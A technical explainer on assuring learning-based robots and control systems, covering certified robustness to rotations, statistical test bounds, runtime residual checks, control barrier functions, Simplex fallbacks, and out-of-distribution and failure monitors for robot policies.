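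Real pixel values don't change linearly with the angle, so DeepG fits lines to the values at a sample of angles, then moves the lines outwards until it can prove that they enclose the pixel's value at every angle in the range. The bounds usually loosen as they pass through the network's layers, so a failure to certify an image doesn't mean that the network gets it wrong. Dividing the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. With ten 1-degree pieces, even interval bounds would work in this example, since they would show that the difference is at least 0.38 and at most 0.42 in each piece. But certifying three transformations in combination, with ten pieces each, would need 1,000 separate proofs.

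*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the layers. For each decision, the program rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and gives the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p, where p is above one half, the smoothed answer cannot change for any additional rotation smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. An additional rotation shifts the distribution of angles. In the worst case, all the angles that produce other answers lie on one side, and R is the shift at which those angles would have half the probability.

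With σ = 10 degrees, the certified range is about 23 degrees either way if p = 0.99, and about 13 degrees if p = 0.9. The program has to estimate p by running the network repeatedly. Even if every run gives the same answer, it takes about 690 runs to show that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, which is a heavy load for a robot that makes many decisions a second.

The formula also assumes that rotating an image by 5 degrees and then by 3 is the same as rotating it by 8. This is only approximately true of digital images, because each rotation estimates brightness between pixels. TSS, a smoothing method from 2021, samples closely spaced angles, bounds how much the image can change between them, and adds random pixel noise to cover that change. The TSS paper reports a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, for rotations up to 30 degrees either way. This means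 that for about three images in ten, the network was right and provably kept its answer throughout that range. Some of its other answers may also have been stable, but this was not proved.

Certifying a system against camera movement is harder, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. Rotating a flat picture does not reproduce these changes. Camera-motion smoothing, introduced in 2022, randomises the camera's position and uses a detailed three-dimensional map of the scene to work out each view. The certificate therefore applies only to the scene as mapped, and does not cover a chair that somebody has moved since or a person who walks into view.

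Certificates share the main weakness of metamorphic tests, since they prove that the output follows a rule but not that the rule is true. The direction-blind predictor, trained only on downhill pushes, would get a perfect certificate for all 360 degrees even though its predictions for uphill pushes are off by 2.7 cm. "Certified accuracy" has the same problem, because the evaluators know the right answer only for the original image and assume that it still applies after the transformation.

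A certificate can even prove that a fault exists. On the table with the 5-degree tilt, the push required after a 30-degree rotation can differ from the level-table rule's result by up to 4.5% of the box's weight. The lower bound on the error caused by a false symmetry then implies that a controller certified as exactly equivariant over that range, for every push, must be wrong by more than 2% of the weight in at least one case. Engineers should therefore measure how far the symmetry holds before choosing the range to certify.

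### What a clean set of tests covers

Suppose that a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 3,000 transformed cases, the bound is about 0.1%. It applies only to the distribution that the cases came from.

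If 2% of the situations in the field lie outside that distribution and nobody knows how the model behaves there, the engineer has to allow for failure in all of them. The overall bound is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

The 2% usually comes from a sample as well. If 20 out of 1,000 recorded field situations lay outside the tested distribution, the true share could be as high as 3.1%. Allowing for both uncertainties raises the overall bound to about 3.2%.

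The tests must also be independent, which transformed cases often aren't. An engineer can produce 3,000 cases by rotating each of 100 recordings 30 times. If a recording that causes a failure at one angle does so at every angle, there are only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. The Apollo researchers took their 1,000 frames from data recorded on a single morning, so those frames couldn't support a bound for driving in general, although they were more than enough to reveal a fault. Certifying each recording would cover the angles between those tested, but only for the same 100 recordings.

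The calculation also assumes that the test detects every failure. If it missed 39% of them, as *AutoMT* did in the drivers' judgement, the bound from 3,000 clean tests would rise from 0.1% to about 0.16%. No such correction is possible when the relation is false, because a model could fail in every field situation of a certain kind without ever violating the relation.

The source of new tests matters more than their number. Ten times as many tests from the familiar distribution would lower the overall bound only from 2.1% to 2.01%. If the engineer could instead check 150 representative cases from the missing 2% against measured answers and found no failures, the bound would fall to about 0.17%.

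## Checking physical and safety constraints while the system runs

Neither good design, testing nor formal verification can guarantee on its own that a learning-based system will meet only what its designers anticipated, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Engineers therefore add checks that run while the system does. Some are statistical alarms for unusual inputs. Others use physics and safety limits:

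- A *plausibility check* compares an output or a sensor reading with known physics or geometry.
- A *residual check* compares what happened with what the model predicted.
- A *safety filter* works out, before the system acts, whether an action could take it outside a set of safe states, and changes the action if so.

Suppose the box-pusher works on the table tilted 5 degrees but still predicts a 4.2 cm slide in every direction, as on a level table. The box must not cross a line 5 cm further down the slope. A plausibility check passes the prediction because 4.2 cm is an ordinary slide. A safety filter that uses the same prediction allows the push because the predicted slide ends short of the line. The box then slides 6.0 cm and crosses the line, and only the residual check can raise an alarm.

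### Plausibility checks

If friction on a level table lies between 0.2 and 0.4, a box released at 0.5 m/s must slide between 3.2 and 6.4 cm. A check against this range will catch a model that predicts 20 cm, but it misses the error from the false symmetry because that prediction falls within the range.

Narrowing the range can make the check reject accurate predictions. With friction between 0.25 and 0.35, the range for a level table is 3.6 to 5.1 cm. The wrong prediction of 4.2 cm still passes, but the true slides of 6.0 and 3.3 cm both fail because the check now depends on the table being level. If the engineer allows for slopes up to 5 degrees, the range widens to between 2.9 and 7.9 cm, which includes the true slides but also lets more wrong predictions through.

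A plausibility check works best when it tests a physical law that holds whatever the scene looks like. For example, checking total energy would have exposed the learned force models that steadily heated simulated water.

### Prediction residuals

The *residual* is the observed result minus the predicted one. On the tilted table, it is +1.8 cm for a downhill push and −0.9 cm for an uphill push. If the engineer sets the alarm at 1 cm in either direction, only the downhill push triggers it. The same false symmetry causes both errors, but a robot that only pushed uphill could run indefinitely without an alarm.

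The residuals differ in size because the tilt affects the downhill slide more than the uphill one. Both also grow with the square of the release speed:

| Release speed | Size of residual, downhill | Size of residual, uphill | Pushes that raise a 1 cm alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.6 cm | 0.3 cm | Neither |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.8 cm | 0.9 cm | Downhill only |
| 0.6 m/s | 2.6 cm | 1.4 cm | Both |

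If the measurements were exact, an alarm set at 20% of the predicted slide would catch both errors at any speed, because the downhill slide is always about 42% longer than predicted and the uphill slide about 22% shorter. But at 0.3 m/s, 20% of the predicted slide is only 3 mm, which is probably less than the camera's error. The camera in the earlier example typically has an error of 4 cm, so even the 1 cm alarm would sound on about 80% of pushes on a level table, and the operators would soon ignore it.

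Averaging many residuals reduces the noise, but the engineer has to average uphill and downhill pushes separately. In a combined average over equal numbers of each, the two errors partly cancel and leave only 0.4 cm.

Residuals also reveal errors late. If the robot tracked the box throughout a downhill slide, the gap between its expected and actual positions would reach 1 cm after about 0.15 seconds. By then the box would have covered 5.2 of its 6.0 cm and crossed the line, so the alarm can stop only the next push. A controller that outputs pushes without predicting their results produces no residual unless the engineer adds a separate predictor.

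### A valid reading that software rejected

A large residual means that the prediction or the measurement is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The Japanese space company ispace (2023) lost a lunar lander in April 2023 after the lander's software mistook one for the other, though no learned model was at fault. By the company's account, a filter rejected correct altitude readings because they were far from the software's incorrect estimate. The filter was included to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed.

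During the descent, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The jump was real but larger than the software allowed for, so the software classified the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s as planned, but when its estimated altitude was zero, it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and then it probably fell.

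Once the software had stopped using the altimeter, no later reading could correct its altitude estimate. Treating a large jump in altitude as a sensor fault is reasonable over gentle terrain, but the route to the landing site crossed a cliff. ispace had changed the site after the February 2021 critical design review, and it concluded that its landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the route.

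Accepting every reading would not have been safe either. The company lost a second lander in June 2025, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon* reports that investigators found problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor. Engineers can reduce the risks of rejecting good readings and accepting bad ones by checking a third source, such as a terrain map or a second altimeter, before rejecting a reading. They can also let the software start using a sensor again if its readings stay consistent after a jump.

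A designer could easily make the same mistake with the box-pusher. Suppose its software treats any slide that differs from the prediction by more than 1 cm as a camera error, discards it, and retrains the model on the rest. It would discard every downhill slide and keep every uphill one. The retrained model would predict 3.3 cm in both directions, and its error on downhill pushes would grow from 1.8 to 2.7 cm.

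### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. The engineer chooses a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

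Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is a constant times h. h may fall quickly far from the boundary of the safe set, but the permitted rate shrinks towards zero near the boundary, so h cannot become negative if the model is right. When the main controller's command would break the inequality, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

Consider a wheeled robot driving straight at a wall. It is a distance D away, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b. An emergency stop takes a distance of v²/(2b), so a suitable function is the gap that would remain afterwards:

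h = D − v²/(2b)

This follows a general recipe that Ames and colleagues describe, in which the engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre and sets h to the smallest safety margin along it. If a is the robot's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). With α(h) = αh, the inequality becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.3, which gives b = 2.94 m/s² on a level floor, and α is 2 per second. At 2 m/s and 2 m from the wall, h is 1.32 m and the robot may accelerate at up to 0.94 m/s². At the same speed and 1 m from the wall, h is 0.32 m and the robot must brake at 2.0 m/s² or more. At 0.68 m, h is zero and the robot needs full braking. The main controller can be an unverified neural network, because the guarantee depends on h, b and the measurements of D and v.

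### Handing control to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor switches from a complex controller to a simple, verified one, rather than adjusting individual commands as a filter does. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and more recently to guard against errors from deep learning.

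The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could recover. For the robot and the wall, the simple controller applies full braking. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, a robot travelling at 2 m/s covers 20 cm between checks, so the monitor must switch while the robot is at least 88 cm from the wall, rather than 68 cm.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares filters with Simplex. A filter can switch its correction on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out motors. It can also reach a state where no command meets every constraint. Simplex avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step, but its monitor switches to the simple controller too early if engineers underestimate the states from which that controller can recover. To reduce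 early switching, Jäger and colleagues calculate the recoverable states in advance for many conditions and use the set that fits the current ones. They tested the method on a physical robot whose main controller had learned to follow a path by imitation. They report that the method kept the robot safe and that its check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the time available.

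ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is a published aviation standard for this pattern, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It describes an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. With this approach, a manufacturer can use a complex function that it cannot certify by traditional methods, and can upgrade that function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. Safety then depends more on the monitor and the recovery function, which must meet the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires.

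The fallback also has to be physically able to prevent the failure. Stopping a box-pushing robot's arm does not stop a box it has already released, so the monitor has to act before the release. The fallback should not normally be another learned controller either. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHIELD* that a learned fallback can be as unpredictable as the main controller outside its training data.

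### When the filter shares the false symmetry

All of these guarantees depend on a model of how the system moves. If the engineer measured the robot's braking on a level floor and assumed that it is the same in every direction, the filter contains the same false symmetry as the controller it is supposed to correct. On a floor with a 5-degree slope, a robot that begins full braking at 2 m/s, 68 cm from the wall, would fare as follows:

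| Direction | Greatest deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level floor | 2.94 m/s² | 68 cm | Stops at the wall |
| Uphill | 3.79 m/s² | 53 cm | Stops 15 cm short |
| Downhill | 2.08 m/s² | 96 cm | Hits the wall at 1.1 m/s |

A filter with a large α would let the robot keep its speed almost until that point. The faulty filter is still better than none, because without it the robot would hit the wall at 2 m/s, with more than three times the energy. But the proof that the robot never reaches the wall no longer applies.

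Ames and colleagues note that a barrier-function controller also steers the system back towards the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to models with such errors. This correction helps only if the robot's actuators have not reached their limits. Here the brakes are already at their limit, so measuring h more often would not shorten the stop.

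Engineers sometimes build a symmetry into the filter on purpose. Calculating a barrier function for every state can take a great deal of computing, and Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis*, show how to calculate it for some states and extend it to the rest by symmetry. Their theorem has three main conditions:

1. The safety limits must be symmetric.
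2. The dynamics must be equivariant, and the transformation must map the set of available commands exactly onto itself.
3. A known set of safe starting states must have the same symmetry.

The method is sound when its conditions hold. A slope breaks the second condition, and so does a robot that can turn harder left than right. An engineer who copied the northward barrier function to the south on a sloping floor would get the error in the table.

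*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close to a physical test of this objection. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to walk at about 1 m/s along a course 3 m long and 1 m wide, which included a wooden ramp that sloped to one side and was covered in slippery plates. An ordinary filter assumed that the robot would move exactly as commanded. With this filter, the robot consistently left the safe area because the slope pushed it sideways.

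Mestres and colleagues treat the slope as a random disturbance and do not discuss symmetry. But the ordinary filter's model is mirror-symmetric. In that model, mirrored commands produce mirrored movements, which is not true on the slope. The experiment therefore supports the objection, although the paper does not say that the walking controller was learned.

### Replies to the objection and their cost

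Engineers can give the filter a margin large enough to cover errors in its model. If the braking robot always assumes a 5-degree downhill slope, it begins full braking 96 cm from the wall and stops in time on any gentler slope. But on a level floor it stops 28 cm too early, and its speed limit at any distance from the wall is 16% lower. The margin also covers only the slopes the engineer considered. On a 10-degree slope, the robot needs 1.67 m to stop, and above about 17 degrees it cannot stop at all.

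*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a filter with this kind of margin on a simulated humanoid whose dynamics did not match the filter's model. Without a filter, one hand passed more than 5 cm into the torso and the feet overlapped by more than 3 cm. With the filter, neither collision occurred. This comparison shows that the filter helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the margin.

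Too much caution can leave the filter with no permissible command. Mestres and colleagues compared several probabilistic filters in simulations with random sideways disturbances. The filters that allowed fewer violations generally ran out of valid commands at smaller disturbances. In a corridor that extended 0.5 to each side, one filter failed when the disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.03, while another lasted until 0.21. The proven guarantees were much weaker than the measured results. A 90% guarantee for each step gives the robot a guaranteed chance of only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of staying safe for 20 steps, but far more of the simulated runs were safe. Guaranteeing a 95% chance over 20 steps would require a failure chance of at most about 0.26% per step.

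Combining filters can recover some of the lost performance. In *Layered Safety* (2026), a Go2 robot had to dodge rolling balls. A fast filter was robust but inefficient, and a filter that planned ahead ran too slowly to react. Using both gave the highest success rate in every scenario.

With an independent sensor that measures the slope, a robot can calculate the right braking distance in each direction and needs no permanent margin for tilt. It still has to know the friction, and if the sensor reads 4 degrees instead of 5, the robot starts braking about 7.5 cm too late. An accelerometer also responds to braking, which at 2.94 m/s² produces the same forward reading as a slope of about 17 degrees, so the robot would have to measure the slope while moving steadily or combine the reading with another sensor's. *CBF-RL* (2025) notes more generally that noisy estimates of a robot's state make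 filters hard to use on real hardware.

The filter's model can also adapt to data, and *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) treats adaptive barrier functions as one of the main types. Yang and colleagues tried a learned correction on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall that weighs about 40 kg. They used two walking controllers, one supplied by the manufacturer and one that they trained by reinforcement learning. The safety layer works in three steps:

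1. For each controller, the researchers recorded about six minutes of walking without obstacles.
2. A second network learned how the robot's actual movement differed from its commanded movement, and how much that difference varied.
3. The filter used both estimates to adjust the commanded velocity 100 times a second, with obstacles modelled as cylinders of 30 cm radius and a margin of 38 cm around the robot's centre of mass.

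An ordinary filter, which ignored the difference between commanded and actual movement, either let the robot hit the obstacle or was so cautious that the robot took almost twice as long to reach its goal. With the learned correction, the robot got past without contact. Yang and colleagues do not report how many runs succeeded, and their proof covers only one obstacle. The layer updated its estimate of the error every 1.2 seconds, so a robot walking at 0.5 m/s would travel about 60 cm before the estimate reflected a change in the ground.

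Data also helped the Go2 on the sloping course. Mestres and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps there and gave the filter the measured disturbances. The robot then completed four of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from 28% to 99%. Because the recordings came from the same course, the result does not show how the filter would perform on another slope. If the ramp sloped the other way, a filter using the old data would correct in the wrong direction.

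An adaptive filter can therefore learn a false symmetry from its own data. Suppose the wheeled robot practises braking only uphill and the filter learns a deceleration of 3.79 m/s². If the filter's model still treats all directions alike, the robot will not brake until it is 53 cm from the wall when driving downhill at 2 m/s. It will then hit the wall at 1.3 m/s, compared with 1.1 m/s if the filter had never adapted.

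## Detecting that the system has left its valid regime

A residual check raises an alarm only after the robot has acted on a wrong prediction. To get an earlier warning, engineers add runtime monitors that detect unfamiliar situations or signs that a task is going wrong. But no monitor can detect a change that leaves its input unchanged, and a symmetric model can remove important changes from the output that a monitor reads.

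### Changes that a monitor cannot see

Many monitors read a model's *features*, the intermediate numbers a network computes from sensor data. Let φ(x) be the features in situation x, and suppose some change turns x into x′.

1. The monitor decides whether to raise an alarm from the features alone.
2. The change leaves the features as they were, so φ(x′) = φ(x).
3. The monitor is therefore exactly as likely to raise an alarm in x′ as in x.
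4. Its detection rate for the change equals its false-alarm rate without the change.

If the monitor raises an alarm on 1% of pushes on a level table, and the features are the same on a tilted one, the alarm rate there will also be 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates together, and a larger monitoring network makes no difference.

Sometimes a change goes undetected because the sensor can't measure it. A camera bolted to the table takes the same picture whether or not the table is level, so nothing computed from the picture can reveal a tilt. Detecting the tilt requires another source of information, such as a tilt sensor. At the earlier tolerance of 2% of the box's weight, the tilt sensor has to distinguish a level table from one that slopes by 0.6 degrees. It also has to be mounted on the table, because a sensor in the arm's base would miss a tilt caused by a single table leg sinking.

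In other cases, the network discards information that the camera captures. If a predictor with built-in rotation symmetry has trained only on northward pushes, a southward push produces the same invariant features, even though the image is different. A monitor that reads the image or the heading can detect the change without a new sensor.

*RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks for this reason. One gives the same output for every rotation of an object, so it cannot flag an unusual pose. The other estimates the pose, which the detector compares with the poses of similar training examples. The detector's *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen unusual case above a randomly chosen familiar one, was 0.91 for handwritten digits, 0.81 for pictures of clothing and 0.82 for molecules. Guessing would give 0.5. The method assumes that the transformation moves the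 whole input, so it does not yet suit a street scene in which one car turns and the background stays still. A flag also shows only that a pose is untested, and the symmetry may well hold there.

The four-step argument applies before the push. Afterwards, the length of the slide gives the tilt away, and a residual check can detect it.

### Traces left by approximate invariance

The argument holds only if the features match exactly. A learned symmetry is usually approximate, so a transformed situation may shift the features slightly, and a monitor can check for that shift.

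A monitor detects a shift more reliably when the shift is large compared with the ordinary variation between familiar situations. If one feature is normally distributed and the monitor's threshold gives 1% false alarms, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the alarm rate only to about 3%, while a shift of three standard deviations raises it to about 75%. Averaging 36 independent readings would make the smaller shift as easy to detect as the larger one. But successive frames from a fixed camera are far from independent, so averaging 36 of them helps much less.

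Training a model longer on rotated examples may therefore improve the model but weaken its monitor. Approximate invariance doesn't help with the camera on the tilted table, because the picture is unchanged. Even a network with no invariance computes the same features, unless the tilt also moves something visible, such as a shadow.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how much each input differs from the training data. A simple detector measures the distance from the input's features to those of the nearest training examples. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes detectors for self-driving vehicles, including one that uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct familiar images. The network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, which raises their score. The paper reports very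 few false alarms and short detection delays in simulation.

These scores measure how unfamiliar a situation is, but a robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia, Sinha and colleagues trained two simulated mobile robots to close a box, then changed the box's size and proportions. The robots still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors based on feature distance flagged every one of these runs, whether the robots succeeded or failed. The detectors correctly identified the boxes as unfamiliar, but their alarms gave no guidance on when to stop the robots.

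For a system that over-trusts a symmetry, missing a real failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. The rotation rule is false on a tilted table, but the picture looks like thousands of training pictures, so its novelty score is low.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a common way to choose the score threshold for raising an alarm. It limits the rate of false alarms without requiring the scores to follow a particular distribution.

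Suppose an engineer sets aside 19 normal pushes that played no part in training, and the detector gives them scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19. For each new push, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes the new push's score.
2. It counts the calibration scores that are at least as high. Call this number k.
3. It computes a p-value, (k + 1)/(19 + 1).
4. It raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below the chosen rate of false alarms, here 5%.

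A new push with a score of 17.5 has two calibration scores above it, so its p-value is 3/20, or 15%, and the monitor does not raise an alarm. A push with a score of 19.5 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/20, or 5%, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The guarantee assumes that the 20 pushes are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new push then has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score. By the same reasoning, a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1% takes at least 99 normal calibration examples, because with fewer examples the smallest possible p-value is above 1%.

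The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so even a detector that gave random scores would satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate that checks 100 moments in a run will raise five false alarms on average. Some robot monitors avoid this by setting one threshold for the whole run.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

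If conditions change after calibration, new pushes are no longer exchangeable with the calibration pushes. Suppose a new lamp adds 10 to every score. The robot pushes as well as before, but about half of its normal pushes now exceed the alarm threshold of 19, up from 5%. A tilt that is invisible to the camera doesn't change the scores, so the monitor still raises alarms at the 5% rate set in calibration, and those alarms are unrelated to the tilt.

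Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) encountered the first problem in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They calibrated the thresholds of their monitor, FAIL-Detect, on successful runs in familiar conditions. When they crumpled the towel at the start or used a new green one, most versions of the monitor performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. The same kind of threshold worked well in simulation, where the shift was a camera moved up 10 cm during the run.

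Xu and colleagues suggest that the successes in new conditions were often slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. That is reasonable if jerky motion is a problem, but relabeling a run because the monitor flagged it would make any monitor look better. They also calibrated separate thresholds on successful runs in each new condition, which helped, but an engineer can do this only for a condition that somebody has foreseen.

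*Weighted* conformal prediction handles a known change in the mix of situations. Suppose a tenth of the calibration pushes took place at night, but half of the pushes do once the robot is in use. The engineer gives each night-time score a weight of 5 and each daytime score a weight of about 0.56, then adds up weights instead of counting scores. This restores the limit on false alarms if the weights are right and pushes at night still look as they did during calibration. The method can't handle a condition that never occurred in calibration, because there are no scores to reweight. Weights based on pictures also can't correct for a tilt that the pictures don't show.

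*Adaptive* versions instead adjust the alarm level α as the system runs. After each successful run, one common rule is

new α = old α + 0.01 × (0.05 − e)

where e is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 if it did not. False alarms make the monitor less sensitive and quiet runs make it slightly more so. If α starts at 5%, the average false-alarm rate over 1,000 successful runs can exceed 5% by at most about 0.6 percentage points, however the conditions change. The rule does not promise to detect anything, and it needs somebody to establish after each run whether the alarm was false. If operators count every run without visible damage as a success, the monitor will gradually learn to ignore a drift out of the valid regime.

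### Detectors that test the symmetry itself

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) detects unfamiliar inputs by using the fact that a learned symmetry may fail on them. It applies several random transformations to an input, measures how far the network departs from the expected behaviour each time, and uses the sum of these departures as the score in a conformal test. In the image experiments, the network had learned to identify the transformation applied, and its error was the measure of departure.

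The network was trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. At a false-alarm rate of 10% on familiar images, the detector caught 84% of pictures of house numbers when it used one transformation and 94% when it used five. It caught only 49% of photographs from a collection much like the training set. Kaur and colleagues tested the detector on images and sound recordings, not on robots.

A detector that measures departures from a symmetry cannot use a built-in one, because the departure is zero for every input. A network that learned its symmetry can also give consistent outputs on an unfamiliar input because it is uncertain both times. Kaur and colleagues got relatively poor results when they compared a classifier's probabilities before and after a transformation. They explain that the network may spread its probability almost evenly over the labels in both cases when the image is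 unfamiliar.

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues later applied the idea to time in *CODiT* (2022). A single frame can't show that a car is skidding or that a camera has frozen, since each frame looks normal by itself. *CODiT* trains a network to identify whether a 16-frame clip has been played at double speed, shuffled, reversed, partly reversed or left unchanged. The network makes more mistakes on unfamiliar driving, so its error again serves as the score.

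In simulated driving that gradually turned foggy, CODiT raised an alarm at the first clip that counted as foggy. For nightfall, its delay averaged 1.4 clips. The 2020 detector based on reconstructing images took 33 clips for fog and 73 for nightfall, and its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 for fog, snow and night, close to guessing. The 2020 paper reported good results for that detector, but this comparison comes from the makers of a rival method. Another detector did slightly better than CODiT in snow. On real videos of skidding cars, one version of CODiT reached an AUC of 0.91. These tests all used recorded or simulated clips, so they don't show whether a car would have had time to react.

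CODiT computes a p-value for each of several transformations and combines the p-values with a formula that assumes they are independent. Two p-values of 10% combine into one of about 5.6%. The assumption is doubtful because all the p-values come from one clip. If the clip is hard to read, both can be low for that reason, and the true figure is closer to 10%. Even so, CODiT's average false-alarm rate matched the chosen level in Kaur and colleagues' tests. They acknowledge that the proof covers one clip, and that a sequence of clips would need a fresh calibration set for each. iDECODe avoids the independence assumption by adding the scores before it computes a single p-value.

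### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several models on the same data and treat differences between their predictions as a warning. The predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. The gate that switched a symmetry off during training used a similar comparison.

If all the models share a symmetry, they also share the errors it causes. Five direction-blind predictors trained on northward pushes would all predict a 6.0 cm slide to the south, agreeing perfectly while being wrong by 2.7 cm. Adding a model without the symmetry might let the monitor detect the error, but as with the gate, that model may disagree only because it lacks data, so its disagreement is a reason to take a measurement.

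Running several large models is also slow. Xu and colleagues tested some scores that need less computation, including one that uses a fixed network with random weights. A second network learns to imitate the fixed one on data from successful runs. The score is the gap between the two networks' outputs, which is usually larger on unfamiliar data because the imitation fails there.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

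Robots often succeed in unfamiliar situations, so recent monitors try to detect failing behaviour directly. Sentinel, a monitor by Agia and colleagues, looks for two kinds of failure. The first is erratic behaviour, in which the robot keeps switching between plans. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel samples many versions of each plan and measures how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm if the total is higher than in nearly all successful runs. The second kind of failure is steadily doing the wrong thing. To detect this, a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) assesses from video whether the task is progressing.

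The second check matters most for over-trust, because a policy that relies on a false symmetry can fail smoothly and confidently, like the arm that kept reaching for the toaster's old position. Agia and colleagues tested changes that mainly caused this kind of consistent failure. Comparing plans alone detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

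*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, that computes a failure score from the last-layer features of a vision-language-action model. It is meant to recognise failures on tasks outside its training data, since nobody can record failures for every instruction a general-purpose robot might receive.

| Monitor | Needs recorded failures | Main results | Physical tests |
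|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | No | 10 of 10 failures detected, 1 false alarm in 10 successes, alarm after 9.6 seconds on average | 20 runs of pushing a chair |
| FAIL-Detect | No | Best balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware | 50 runs with a two-armed robot |
| SAFE | Yes | Average AUC in simulation of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones | 13 tasks, 60 runs each |

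*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect's figures average the best of several scores in each test, so an engineer, who would have to pick one score in advance, should expect somewhat lower results. Sentinel detected every failure in its hardware tests, but its true detection rate could be as low as 69%, and its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Its threshold came from only ten successful runs, too few for a conformal threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

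The tests in *SAFE* also found that a policy's own confidence revealed little. Four measures based on the model's output probabilities had average AUCs between 0.48 and 0.62. Three simple distance measures based on the policy's features had AUCs above 0.8 on familiar tasks, but their advantage shrank on new tasks, where one fell from 0.80 to 0.67. *SAFE* sets its alarm threshold on familiar tasks and then applies it to new ones. The two sets of tasks are not exchangeable, so the conformal guarantee does not strictly carry over.

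SAFE uses only the policy's features, so the shared-features argument applies to it. It can still detect failures after a hidden change because failure itself alters the scene. In one example, when the robot dropped a pot, the features moved into a region typical of failures. FAIL-Detect has a related weakness. Xu and colleagues noticed that its learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a monitor could miss a change in the scene that the camera shows clearly.

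### How much warning the alarms give

Sentinel's fast check needs many sampled plans, and Xu and colleagues found that it took 1.45 seconds per time step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. SAFE adds less than a millisecond. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, Sentinel's check usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have ended. They left out Sentinel's vision-language model, which would have been slower still. Agia and colleagues report an average response time of 14 seconds for GPT-4o over the internet, which they consider acceptable for a robot that is stuck but not for one that is about to hit something.

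Average detection time can mislead when it leaves out missed failures. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) defines it as the mean time to an alarm among the failures that the monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches two failures out of ten, both after 2 seconds, so its average is 2 seconds. A second monitor catches those two equally fast and the other eight after 10 seconds. Its average is 8.4 seconds, although it is the better monitor. *SAFE* removes this distortion by counting a missed failure as if the alarm came at the end of the run.

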